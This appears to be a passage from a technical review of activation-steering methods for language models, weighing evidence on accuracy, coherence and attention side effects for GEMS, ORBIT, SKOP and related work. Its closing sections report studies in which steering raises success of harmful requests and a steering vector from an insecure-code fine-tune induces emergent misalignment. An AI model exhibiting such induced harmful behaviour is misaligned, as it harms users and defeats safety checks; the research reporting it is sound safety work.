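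A weaker version of the claim is reasonable, because GEMS does not rotate what an MLP block has just written, whereas rotating the full layer output does. GEMS also probably changes the MLP block's input only slightly. Deng doesn't report the length of the attention outputs, but the published results allow a rough estimate. The GEMS pushes at all twelve layers add up to about the length of one attention output, and they displaced the stream by about 0.9 at layer 22. If later layers neither amplified nor erased the pushes, a typical attention output is about 0.9 long, compared with 10.5 for the stream at layer 14. Turning that output by 8.6° then turns the MLP block's input by less than 1°, or about 3° including the pushes from earlier layers.

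Keeping the steering vector out of the MLP blocks completely might also weaken its effect. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered refusal through the residual stream in three small models. When they subtracted the steering vector from the inputs of the MLP blocks, the effect fell by 45% on average, so steering works partly through those blocks, at least for refusal.

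### Applying GEMS to the full layer output

Deng's main evidence for changing the attention output comes from applying the same operation to the full layer output instead. The instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-4B then solved 2 of 50 GSM8K problems, compared with 46 without steering and 49 with GEMS at the attention output. The memos and trolley answers also collapsed into repetition in both the base and instruction-tuned models. Deng concludes that changing the full layer output corrupts the model's factual knowledge.

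However, the test changes both where the push is applied and how large it is. The angle is the same in both conditions, but the stream vector is much longer than the attention output, so turning it by that angle takes a larger push. The table combines the estimate above with the stream lengths that Deng measured on the unsteered memo prompt.

| | Attention output | Full layer output |
|---|---|---|
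| Length at layer 14 | about 0.9 | 10.5 |
| Turn at layer 14 | 8.6° | 8.6° |
| Sideways push at layer 14 | about 0.13 | 1.57 |
| Sum of the pushes over twelve layers | about 0.9 | 11.2 |

The push is therefore roughly twelve times as large in the full-layer condition, and in total it is about as long as the stream itself in the middle layers. If all the turns went the same way, they would add up to nearly 60°. A stream that started at a right angle to the steering direction would then have a cosine similarity of about 0.85 with it. When Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations at a fixed length, a cosine of 0.7 raised perplexity about 150-fold. They steered other models at a single layer, and in Deng's test the blocks between the rotations may have undone some of the turn. Even so, a push this large could explain the collapse without any special damage to stored facts.

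The way the text failed also suggests that the steering was too strong. The memo focused on "self-assertive certainty" and then repeated "self-erasure" until it was cut off, which resembles the text that plain addition produced with the same three vectors. A model that had only lost its facts might have written fluent text with false statements.

### How strength changes the comparison

*Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) shows how much a comparison of steering locations can depend on the strength chosen. Its training-free method, STARS, generates several answers in parallel and pushes their activations apart in orthogonal directions, so that the answers differ more. The researchers used it with Gemma-1.1-2B to write 20 software tests for each program in a set. They steered either the attention heads' outputs, just before the output projection,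 or what they call the residual stream. They set the strength relative to the size of the activations at the steered location. These are the results at a sampling temperature of 0.6, where coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run.

| Place | Relative strength | Tests with valid syntax | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 93% | 3% |
| Attention heads | 0.1 | 89% | 12% |
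| Attention heads | 0.5 | 79% | 34% |
| Residual stream | 0.1 | 91% | 33% |
| Residual stream | 0.5 | 25% | 0% |

Steering the stream does poorly at a strength of 0.5, but at 0.1 it gives about the same coverage as steering the attention heads at 0.5, with fewer syntax errors. The researchers conclude that attention tolerates stronger changes. This is true of their strength setting, but it is little evidence of which place gives the better trade-off. The attention heads may still have some advantage, since their best coverage was about eight points higher than the stream's at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.4.

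### A test matched for size

A fairer version of Deng's test would calculate how far GEMS moves the attention output for each token and layer, then rotate the full layer output enough to move it the same distance. By the estimate above, that rotation would be about 0.7° at layer 14 instead of 8.6°. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a similar control to compare directions, rescaling each alternative to the length of the original steering vector.

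Steering vectors of equal size may still steer the model by different amounts at the two places, so the test should cover a range of steering strengths at both. The better place is the one that preserves more accuracy when the attributes are expressed equally strongly.

The claim about the MLP blocks needs a separate test. A simple one would add the same vector to the stream either just before or just after each MLP block. If exposing the MLP block to the change causes the damage, adding the vector afterwards should preserve more accuracy.

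Changing the attention output has a practical advantage for methods that keep the vector's length fixed. A rotation moves a vector by at most twice its length, so even a badly chosen angle has a limited effect on the residual stream in any one layer. This is true whether or not the MLP blocks store the model's facts.

### How steering diverts attention

Steering can also change which tokens the model attends to. An attention head compares a query vector q from the current token with a key vector k from each token it can read. The score for token j is

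q · k_j / √d

where d is the number of entries in each vector. A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The head then uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors, which carry the information it passes on.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied steering that adds a vector r to the query with strength λ. This changes the score for token j by λ(r · k_j)/√d. Softmax ignores any amount added equally to every score, so only the differences between tokens matter. For tokens i and j, the gap between the scores changes by

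λ r · (k_i − k_j) / √d

In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of a head's attention. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens and the rest the tail. When a power-seeking vector was added at a strength of 4, the focus tokens lost at least a tenth of the head's total attention to the tail in 31% of cases, counting each head at each generation step as one case.

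The effect appears in the steered model's answers to math problems. One problem gave the cost of a pizza delivery as $15 and asked for the total with a tip, but the model replied that it could not solve this because the cost was missing.

Preventing all shifts in attention would eliminate the steering effect, because query steering affects the model only by shifting attention. On TruthfulQA, removing the directions responsible for just 20% of the variation in the keys eliminated most of the effect.

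### Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections

SKOP, which Luo and colleagues published in May 2026, removes only the part of the steering vector that shifts attention between the focus and the tail. It prepares a correction for each head as follows:

1. Run the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary examples of mathematics, instructions, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. At each step, the focus is the smallest set of tokens that receives 80% of the head's attention.
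2. Pair focus tokens with tail tokens, and calculate the difference between their keys, Δk. Average the products ΔkΔkᵀ to get a matrix M.
3. Find the main directions of M (its leading eigenvectors), taking enough of them to cover 90% of its total. These are the columns of U.
4. Remove those directions from the steering vector: r̃ = r − UUᵀr.

The quantity rᵀMr measures how strongly the steering vector changes the score gaps between focus and tail. SKOP ranks the heads by rᵀMr/‖r‖² and corrects only the top 20%, while the other heads keep the original steering vector. The preparation needs no gradients and takes less than five minutes on one GPU.

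For example, suppose a head has two focus tokens with keys (3, 1) and (3, −1), and one tail token with key (0, 0). The query is (1, 0), the steering vector is (−1, 0.5) and the strength is 1. The example omits the division by √d for simplicity. The key differences are (3, 1) and (3, −1), so M has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its main direction, (1, 0), covers 90% of the total. Removing this direction from the steering vector leaves (0, 0.5).

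| Token | Attention without steering | With the original vector | With SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First focus token | 49% | 51% | 72% |
| Second focus token | 49% | 19% | 26% |
| Tail token | 2% | 31% | 2% |

The original vector moves nearly a third of the attention to the tail token. The corrected vector still changes what the head reads, but only by moving attention from one focus token to the other. Luo and colleagues suspect that such shifts account for most of the steering effect that SKOP retains, but have not tested this directly.

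### Results for SKOP and other places

Luo and colleagues compared SKOP with methods that act at several other places in the network. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards power seeking, wealth seeking, corrigibility and truthfulness, one at a time. The table's behaviour score averages GPT-4o's 1-to-4 ratings of the first three. The last column averages scores on four tests of other abilities: IFBench (following instructions), ARC-Challenge (science questions), HellaSwag (common sense) and GSM8K.

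| Method | Place | Behaviour score | TruthfulQA | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 1.83 | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| Contrastive activation addition | Residual stream | 2.46 | 76.8 | 20.3 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | Attention head outputs | 2.44 | 66.8 | 26.4 |
| Addition | Normalised attention input | 2.72 | 81.6 | 16.9 |
| Angular Steering | Normalised attention input | 2.12 | 56.9 | 49.7 |
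| Query steering | Queries | 2.61 | 66.1 | 26.6 |
| SKOP | Queries | 2.60 | 65.9 | 55.5 |

The damage depends on more than where the change is made. Two methods change the normalised attention input, and they have the highest and lowest behaviour scores of all the steered runs. The higher-scoring method also does far more damage. On Llama, steering the head outputs appears to do slightly less damage than steering the stream, at a similar behaviour score. On Gemma-2-9B, however, steering the stream was much stronger (2.38 against 1.97) and did only three points more damage.

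These comparisons probably overstate the damage that the simpler methods do in normal use. Luo and colleagues applied them at every layer and, for methods that act on heads, at every head, although Inference-Time Intervention normally changes only selected heads. They also chose the strength that gave the most steering, regardless of the damage.

Compared with ordinary query steering, SKOP cut the loss in other abilities from 33 points to 4 on Llama and from 32 points to 7 on Gemma. On 100 GSM8K problems with power-seeking steering, it also cut false claims of missing information from 11% of answers to 1% and raised accuracy from 53% to 70%. Accuracy without steering was 75%. The power-seeking score barely changed, from 2.50 to 2.43.

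The claim that SKOP retains over 95% of the steering effect fits the Llama results, where its scores are 98% to 102% of those for ordinary query steering. Its gains over the unsteered model, a stricter measure, are 94% to 111% of those for ordinary query steering. The Gemma results are inconsistent. In the main comparison, SKOP steered more strongly than ordinary query steering on three of the four behaviours. But in a separate test of power seeking, ordinary steering scored 2.61, compared with 1.93 in the main comparison, while SKOP scored 2.25 in both. In the separate test, SKOP therefore kept only 64% of ordinary steering's gain over the unsteered score of 1.62.

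Luo and colleagues also controlled for vector length, which Deng's full-layer test did not do. In the heads that SKOP corrects, they kept the original directions but shortened the vectors to the length that SKOP leaves. These shortened vectors scored nearly the same as SKOP on TruthfulQA (64.5 against 64.1) but averaged only 36.4 on HellaSwag and GSM8K, compared with 62.6 for SKOP. The improvement therefore comes from removing particular directions rather than from shortening the vectors.

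Diverted attention should matter more when the answer depends on a few words in a long text. To test this, the team hid a fact in 16,000 tokens of filler and steered Llama to put its answers in quotation marks. The model retrieved the fact 98% of the time without steering, 73% with ordinary query steering and 88% with SKOP. SKOP also produced the quotation marks in 72% of answers, compared with 36%.

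These results may not hold for changes made elsewhere in the network. A change to the residual stream affects queries, keys, values and MLP inputs together, so no single term captures the shift in attention. In the refusal experiments by Cheng and colleagues, holding all attention weights at their unsteered values reduced the effect of steering the residual stream by only 9% on average. Attention shifts therefore contributed little to steering in those experiments, which did not measure whether the shifts harmed other abilities.

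### Orthogonal to keys, not to other attributes

GEMS makes the vectors for different attributes orthogonal to one another, whereas SKOP makes one steering vector orthogonal to certain differences between attention keys, so that steering interferes less with reading the text. Luo and colleagues steered only one behaviour at a time.

SKOP's correction can even increase the overlap between attributes. In the example above, suppose a second attribute has the steering vector (1, 0.5). Its cosine similarity with the first vector, (−1, 0.5), is −0.6. Removing the direction (1, 0) turns both vectors into (0, 0.5), so the attributes can no longer be steered separately in that head.

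Gram-Schmidt can still make the corrected vectors orthogonal to each other if they remain distinct. The results are combinations of the corrected vectors, so they stay orthogonal to the key directions that SKOP removed. If Gram-Schmidt were applied first, SKOP's correction could undo the orthogonality between the attributes' vectors.

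## Effects on task accuracy and fluency

GEMS and ORBIT are meant to add attributes without harming anything else the model does. Deng checked this with mathematics problems and perplexity, while Ghasemi and colleagues used coherence ratings and six short benchmarks. In both cases the steered models scored close to the unsteered ones, but a method that barely steers would pass the same tests.

### GEMS on mathematics problems

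Deng gave the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-4B the first 50 problems in the GSM8K test set. The steering vectors were for empathy, accountability and minimalism, which have nothing to do with arithmetic, so any change in accuracy is a side effect. The model always picked its most likely next token (greedy decoding) and could write up to 8,000 tokens per answer. A script extracted the final number, and Deng checked by hand every answer it marked wrong.

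| Condition | Problems solved | Stuck in a loop | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 46 (92%) | 3 | 1 |
| GEMS, three attributes | 49 (98%) | 0 | 1 |
| GEMS without orthogonalisation | 46 (92%) | 2 | 2 |
| GEMS without the layer schedule | 48 (96%) | 0 | 2 |
| GEMS, accountability only | 48 (96%) | 1 | 1 |
| GEMS, minimalism only | 46 (92%) | 3 | 1 |
| Plain addition, three attributes | 2 (4%) | – | – |

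The apparent gain from 92% to 98% comes from three problems. If both conditions were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 36% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 81–97% without steering and 90–100% with GEMS. A paired test is more sensitive because both runs used the same problems. With GEMS, the model solved every problem it had solved without steering and three more, which gives p = 0.25. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 17.

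In all three problems, the unsteered model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. In the one remaining error, the model answered 12 in both runs, where the answer key has 13. GEMS therefore did not correct any calculation that the unsteered model had finished. Greedy decoding is prone to loops, and almost any small disturbance can get the model out of one. Random vectors of the same length might have worked equally well, but Deng did not try them on GSM8K.

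The differences between GEMS and its variants are just as uncertain. Reliably telling 92% accuracy from 98% would take about 200 problems per condition, but fifty are enough to show that GEMS avoids the collapse seen with plain addition, where the model's reasoning failed along with its final answers.

### Perplexity on Wikipedia text

Deng also measured perplexity on 100 passages from Wikitext-2, this time with the base version of the model.

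| Condition | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 14.82 | – |
| GEMS | 15.15 | +2.2% |
| GEMS without orthogonalisation | 15.49 | +4.5% |
| GEMS without the layer schedule | 16.08 | +8.5% |
| Plain addition | 25,173 | about 1,700 times as high |

With GEMS, the typical probability of the correct next token falls from 6.7% to 6.6%. It falls further in the two variants, which Deng takes as evidence that orthogonalisation and the schedule both protect language quality. But both variants also steer the model more strongly, which could explain the larger drops.

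Deng's earlier sweep of steering strengths gives a rough idea of how much the length of the push matters. When the strength of plain addition doubled from 0.05 to 0.10, the rise in log perplexity became 4.9 times as large, so it grows at least as fast as the square of the push. Without orthogonalisation, the push is about 1.5 times as long, which by the square rule should raise perplexity to 15.56. The measured value is 15.49, so the longer push can explain the whole difference.

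Removing the schedule makes the total push 1.5 to 1.8 times as large, depending on whether the weights still shrink in the later layers. The same rule predicts a perplexity between 15.6 and 15.9, slightly below the measured 16.08. The gap may depend on which layers receive the extra push.

### Whether the comparison with plain addition is fair

Deng concludes that avoiding collapse requires both a fixed length and steering at the attention output. However, no condition removes the fixed length alone, as plain addition also removes orthogonalisation and the schedule.

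GEMS still works without orthogonalisation and without the schedule, but this doesn't establish that the fixed length is the cause, because plain addition also changes the size of the push. Deng lists the weights 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04 for all experiments on this model. In GEMS, these are proportions of the attention output's length, while plain addition has no such length to scale them by. With unit vectors, adding the attributes at these weights would give a push of about 0.225 per layer, which would keep perplexity below 100 according to the earlier sweep.

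The measured perplexity of 25,173 instead corresponds to a strength of about 0.25 per vector, again assuming unit vectors. The table compares this with the earlier estimate for GEMS.

| | GEMS | Plain addition |
|---|---|---|
| Push at layer 14 | about 0.13 | about 0.7 |
| Sum of the pushes over twelve layers | about 0.9 | about 8.4 |
| Perplexity | 15.15 | 25,173 |

Plain addition therefore applied about nine times as much steering strength in total. The two conditions were also not matched for steering effect, because Deng did not score the attributes in the GSM8K answers or in any text comparable across the two methods.

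The gap in perplexity would probably be much smaller if plain addition and GEMS pushed equally hard. At 0.05, the lowest strength in the sweep, plain addition still pushed nearly twice as hard as GEMS and raised perplexity by 47%. By the square rule, reducing the push to the size of GEMS would lower that increase to around 12%. The increase for GEMS was 2.2%, so it may have a real advantage, but the estimate depends on a rough figure for the length of the attention output and is too uncertain to confirm this.

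The length correction barely changes the attention output at the published weights, so it is unlikely to explain any remaining advantage. GEMS would probably score about the same without it.

### ORBIT's coherence and benchmark scores

The table averages the coherence scores from the main tests by Ghasemi and colleagues, which covered three models and two benchmarks.

| Attributes | Unsteered | Summed vectors | K-Steering | ORBIT |
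|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0 | 87.3 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
| 2 | 92.0 | 86.2 | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| 3 | 92.0 | 86.5 | 88.6 | 87.9 |

ORBIT was more coherent than summed vectors in 16 of the 18 settings, though usually by only a few points. The gap depends partly on the tuning, which was chosen to strengthen the summed vectors' effect even though this lost some coherence.

In the harder tests, ORBIT lost its advantage and was less coherent than summed vectors. With four tones on Llama-3.1-8B, coherence was 85.5 for ORBIT and 87.0 for summed vectors, and with five tones it was 81.6 and 87.2. On 15 random pairs of traits on Llama-3.2-3B, ORBIT scored 84.9 and summed vectors 88.9. ORBIT expressed the attributes more strongly in all of these tests, so its stronger effect appears to reduce coherence, as it does with other methods.

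The coherence ratings seem fairly consistent between judges. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescored the Qwen results on personality traits, its ratings correlated at 0.86 with GPT-4o-mini's.

To test general abilities, the team used tinyBenchmarks, shortened versions of well-known tests. These are the accuracies for Qwen-2.5-7B, in per cent.

| Attributes steered | MMLU | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande |
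|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 69 | 89 | 85 | 68 | 57 |
| 1 | 65 | 69 | 87 | 85 | 68 | 56 |
| 2 | 66 | 65 | 87 | 85 | 71 | 56 |
| 3 | 65 | 65 | 87 | 85 | 70 | 56 |

Average accuracy falls only from 72.5% to 71.3% when three attributes are steered, and the largest drop is four points, on HellaSwag. On Llama-3.2-3B, most scores also stay within three points of the unsteered model's. With about 100 questions per test, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

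Ghasemi and colleagues say the scores stayed stable because ORBIT changes only a small subspace. They report no benchmark scores for summed vectors, so it is unclear whether ORBIT preserves these abilities better than summing does. Five of the six tests are multiple-choice. The sixth, GSM8K, requires the model to write out its reasoning, and accuracy on it did not change.

### Turning up the boost

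For every pair of traits on Qwen-2.5-7B, Ghasemi and colleagues varied the strength of ORBIT's optional boost from 0 to 4 times its default, and did the same for summed vectors.

| Multiple of the default | ORBIT: attribute score | ORBIT: coherence | Summed vectors: attribute score | Summed vectors: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.43 | 86.2 | 2.13 | 92.9 |
| 0.25 | 2.78 | 85.0 | 2.15 | 92.5 |
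| 0.5 | 2.99 | 85.5 | 2.16 | 90.1 |
| 1 | 3.51 | 82.2 | 2.02 | 45.8 |
| 2 | 4.12 | 56.6 | 1.90 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 4.07 | 30.5 | 0.14 | 0.0 |

The ORBIT paper describes the method's operating range as wide and stable, which is true only up to the default boost. Doubling the default lowers coherence from 82.2 to 56.6, and doubling it again lowers coherence by another 26 points without strengthening the attributes.

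In the sweep, the rotation alone lowers coherence by 6.7 points, from 92.9 to 86.2, and the default boost lowers it by another 4.0. The boost also supplies most of the steering effect, so ORBIT's rotation, which keeps the activation's length fixed, reduces coherence more and steers less than the boost, which changes the length.

ORBIT still clearly beat summed vectors here. The best attribute score for summed vectors at any strength was 2.16, below what ORBIT reached with rotation alone. Comparing across strengths gives better evidence than the comparison at one setting, but ORBIT also acts at many more places in the network and has a gate, and either difference could explain its advantage.

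The curve was much flatter for the humour and sycophancy pair on Llama-3.1-8B. ORBIT's coherence stayed at 89 or above even at four times the tuned boost, but the attribute score rose only to 2.8, less than the Qwen model reached at its default setting. Coherence may have been stable partly because the boost had little effect on these traits.

### What the measures miss

Perplexity on a fixed text is a poor measure of how fluently a model writes, because the model predicts each token from the original passage and its own mistakes never accumulate. Suppose steering gave the model a 0.1% chance of falling into a loop at each token. The perplexity of a Wikipedia passage would hardly change, but about 63% of 1,000-token answers would end up in a loop.

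Measuring the model's generated text avoids this problem. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), activation steering raised the perplexity of generated text in 9 of 12 scenarios. Perplexity can miss repetitive loops, so the evaluation also needs a coherence rating or a direct check for repetition.

Coherence ratings can miss factual errors. When Ghasemi and colleagues searched for acceptable steering strengths, they told the judge not to assess factual correctness, so a fluent, well-organised answer full of invented facts could score 100. Attribute ratings can also be high when the text is incoherent. Steering Llama-3.1-8B at layer 16 with summed vectors gave an attribute score of 6.1 for humour and sycophancy, the highest at any layer tested, but the outputs were largely gibberish.

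The most basic problem with coherence scores is that weak steering barely lowers them. K-Steering kept a coherence of 91 to 94 on the Qwen model, where it barely affected the attributes. In a separate test of trait pairs on Llama-3.1-8B, MAT-Steer also barely affected the attributes, and it scored 97.8, compared with 97.7 for the unsteered model.

Xenos and colleagues saw the same pattern when they raised the minimum quality score for steered text from 75 to 90 out of 100. This removed much of the stronger methods' measured effect on emotions. Contrastive activation addition lost 94 percentage points of its improvement, and their own method lost 64. Angular Steering lost almost nothing because its effect was weak and its text already met the stricter standard.

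Scores on standard benchmarks can also stay steady while other behaviour gets worse. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering typically changed accuracy on two knowledge tests by less than five percentage points, but made attempts to get the models to comply with harmful requests succeed more often.

### Comparing quality at equal effect

A fair comparison asks how much quality each method retains when it steers equally well:

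1. Run each method over a range of strengths and have judges score every target attribute in the generated text, without knowing which method produced it.
2. For each method, find the strength at which all the attributes reach the same target levels. An average is not enough, since one strong attribute could hide a weak one.
3. Fix those strengths and run the methods on new prompts.
4. Compare accuracy, coherence and factual errors, with enough examples to detect a loss that would matter in use.

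Testing each method at only one strength cannot show this trade-off. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), a study of how steering affects coherence and accuracy, acknowledges that it tested only one strength and that a lower one might have preserved more. Deng's GSM8K test has the same limitation because it uses a single set of weights.

Yang and colleagues varied the strength of each adjustable method and compared the resulting trade-offs between effects and side effects, which generally grew together. Methods with learned interventions tended to have better trade-offs than those without training. Spherical Steering, GEMS and ORBIT are all training-free, but the study tested only the first of these.

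A comparison can also limit the loss in quality and find the strongest effect within that limit. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for contrastive activation addition, with four models and seven behaviours. Raj chose the layer using only tests of behaviour, then chose the steering strength with the largest effect among those that kept the lower confidence bound on any accuracy loss within a set limit on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. All settings were then fixed before the final test on new questions.

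A setting passed the final test if it still had a reliable effect on behaviour and all three benchmarks stayed within the budget. Among the settings that steered at all, 37.5% passed with a budget of one percentage point, 72.7% with three points and 76.8% with five. Settings that look safe on the data used to choose them therefore often fail a second test.

Some of those failures may reflect the strictness of the test. If steering changes whether 5% of 1,500 answers are correct, with equal gains and losses, the lower bound on the change in accuracy is about 1.1 points below zero, so a harmless setting would fail the one-point budget. With 100 questions, roughly the size of each test used for ORBIT, the bound would be 4.4 points below zero, so ORBIT's benchmark results cannot rule out losses of several points.

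Staying within the budget protects only the abilities that the benchmarks measure. Raj found that some accepted settings still harmed performance outside the three protected tests, and that effects on multiple-choice questions did not always carry over to written answers.

The loss of accuracy can depend on the attribute as well as the method. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method lowered MMLU accuracy by 4 points when steering for compassion and by about 16 when steering for honesty, at the steering strength chosen for each. Another method changed accuracy by no more than about 3 points for either attribute. Results for empathy, accountability and minimalism may therefore not apply to other sets of attributes, even with the same method.

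### Invented facts in steered summaries

Summarisation is a useful test of factual accuracy because a reader can check each summary against its source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, steering topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity one at a time. They built each steering vector from 100 pairs of texts and applied it at strengths from −5 to 5.

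Steering changed the topic, sentiment and readability of the summaries as intended, but at strengths above about 2 in either direction, quality fell substantially in every model. The summaries first included made-up facts that suited the target property, such as good news that was not in the source when the target was positive sentiment. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with that property.

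A summary in the first stage can be grammatical, consistent and responsive while misreporting its source, so the coherence ratings used to evaluate ORBIT would register only the second stage if the judge ignores facts. Steering sentiment led to invented facts much more often than steering readability did, presumably because making a text more positive encourages changes to its content. The evidence for the two stages comes from reading examples, and Braun and colleagues caution that their automatic measures may miss subtle inventions, so it is unclear how common invented facts are at moderate steering strengths.

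Prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries. Steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models, but the two were about equally effective in larger ones. Combining them gave the best trade-off between control and quality at moderate steering strengths. In Gemma 3 12B, a prompt plus steering at a strength of 0.5 shifted sentiment about as far as steering alone at 1.5. At higher strengths, the combination also made the damage to quality worse.

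Braun and colleagues also tried a gate that skipped tokens whose activations already expressed the property more strongly than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but weakened the steering. ORBIT's gate is based on similar reasoning, so some of ORBIT's coherence may come from steering fewer tokens rather than from keeping the activation's length fixed.

### Effects on other behaviour

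Steering one behaviour can unintentionally change others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) tested 67 behaviours in three models and found that these side effects were widespread. Similarity between the steering vectors explained at most 23% of them. In some cases, steering towards one behaviour strengthened a second, while steering towards the second weakened the first. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this asymmetry. Making the vectors orthogonal would therefore leave many of these side effects in place.

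The most serious example involves emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect through steering. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code and recorded the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on the same programming requests. They then added the average difference between the two to the original model as a steering vector.

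An answer counted as misaligned if it was harmful and had a coherence score above 50. On the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, the model family and size that Deng used, steering raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 18% on one set of harmful requests and from 0.3% to 27% on another. The fine-tuned model's shares were lower, at 11.5% and 22%.

The share of harmful answers depended strongly on steering strength. In the 27-billion-parameter version, it was 0.3% at a strength of 1, 37% at 2.5 and 13% at 3. It fell to 0% at 5, but only because the text had broken down. Average coherence at that strength was 4 out of 100, compared with 94 at a strength of 1. Much of the text was still coherent at the most harmful setting, a moderate 2.5, so checking only for garbled text could miss the problem. Counting only harmful answers could make the breakdown at higher strengths look like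 an improvement in safety.

These vectors came from a model trained on insecure code. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code did not cause a comparable increase in harmful answers, so the result does not imply that steering for concision or empathy is dangerous. But neither the GEMS nor the ORBIT tests measured how steered models respond to harmful requests, and high scores for mathematics or coherence would not reveal a change in those responses.
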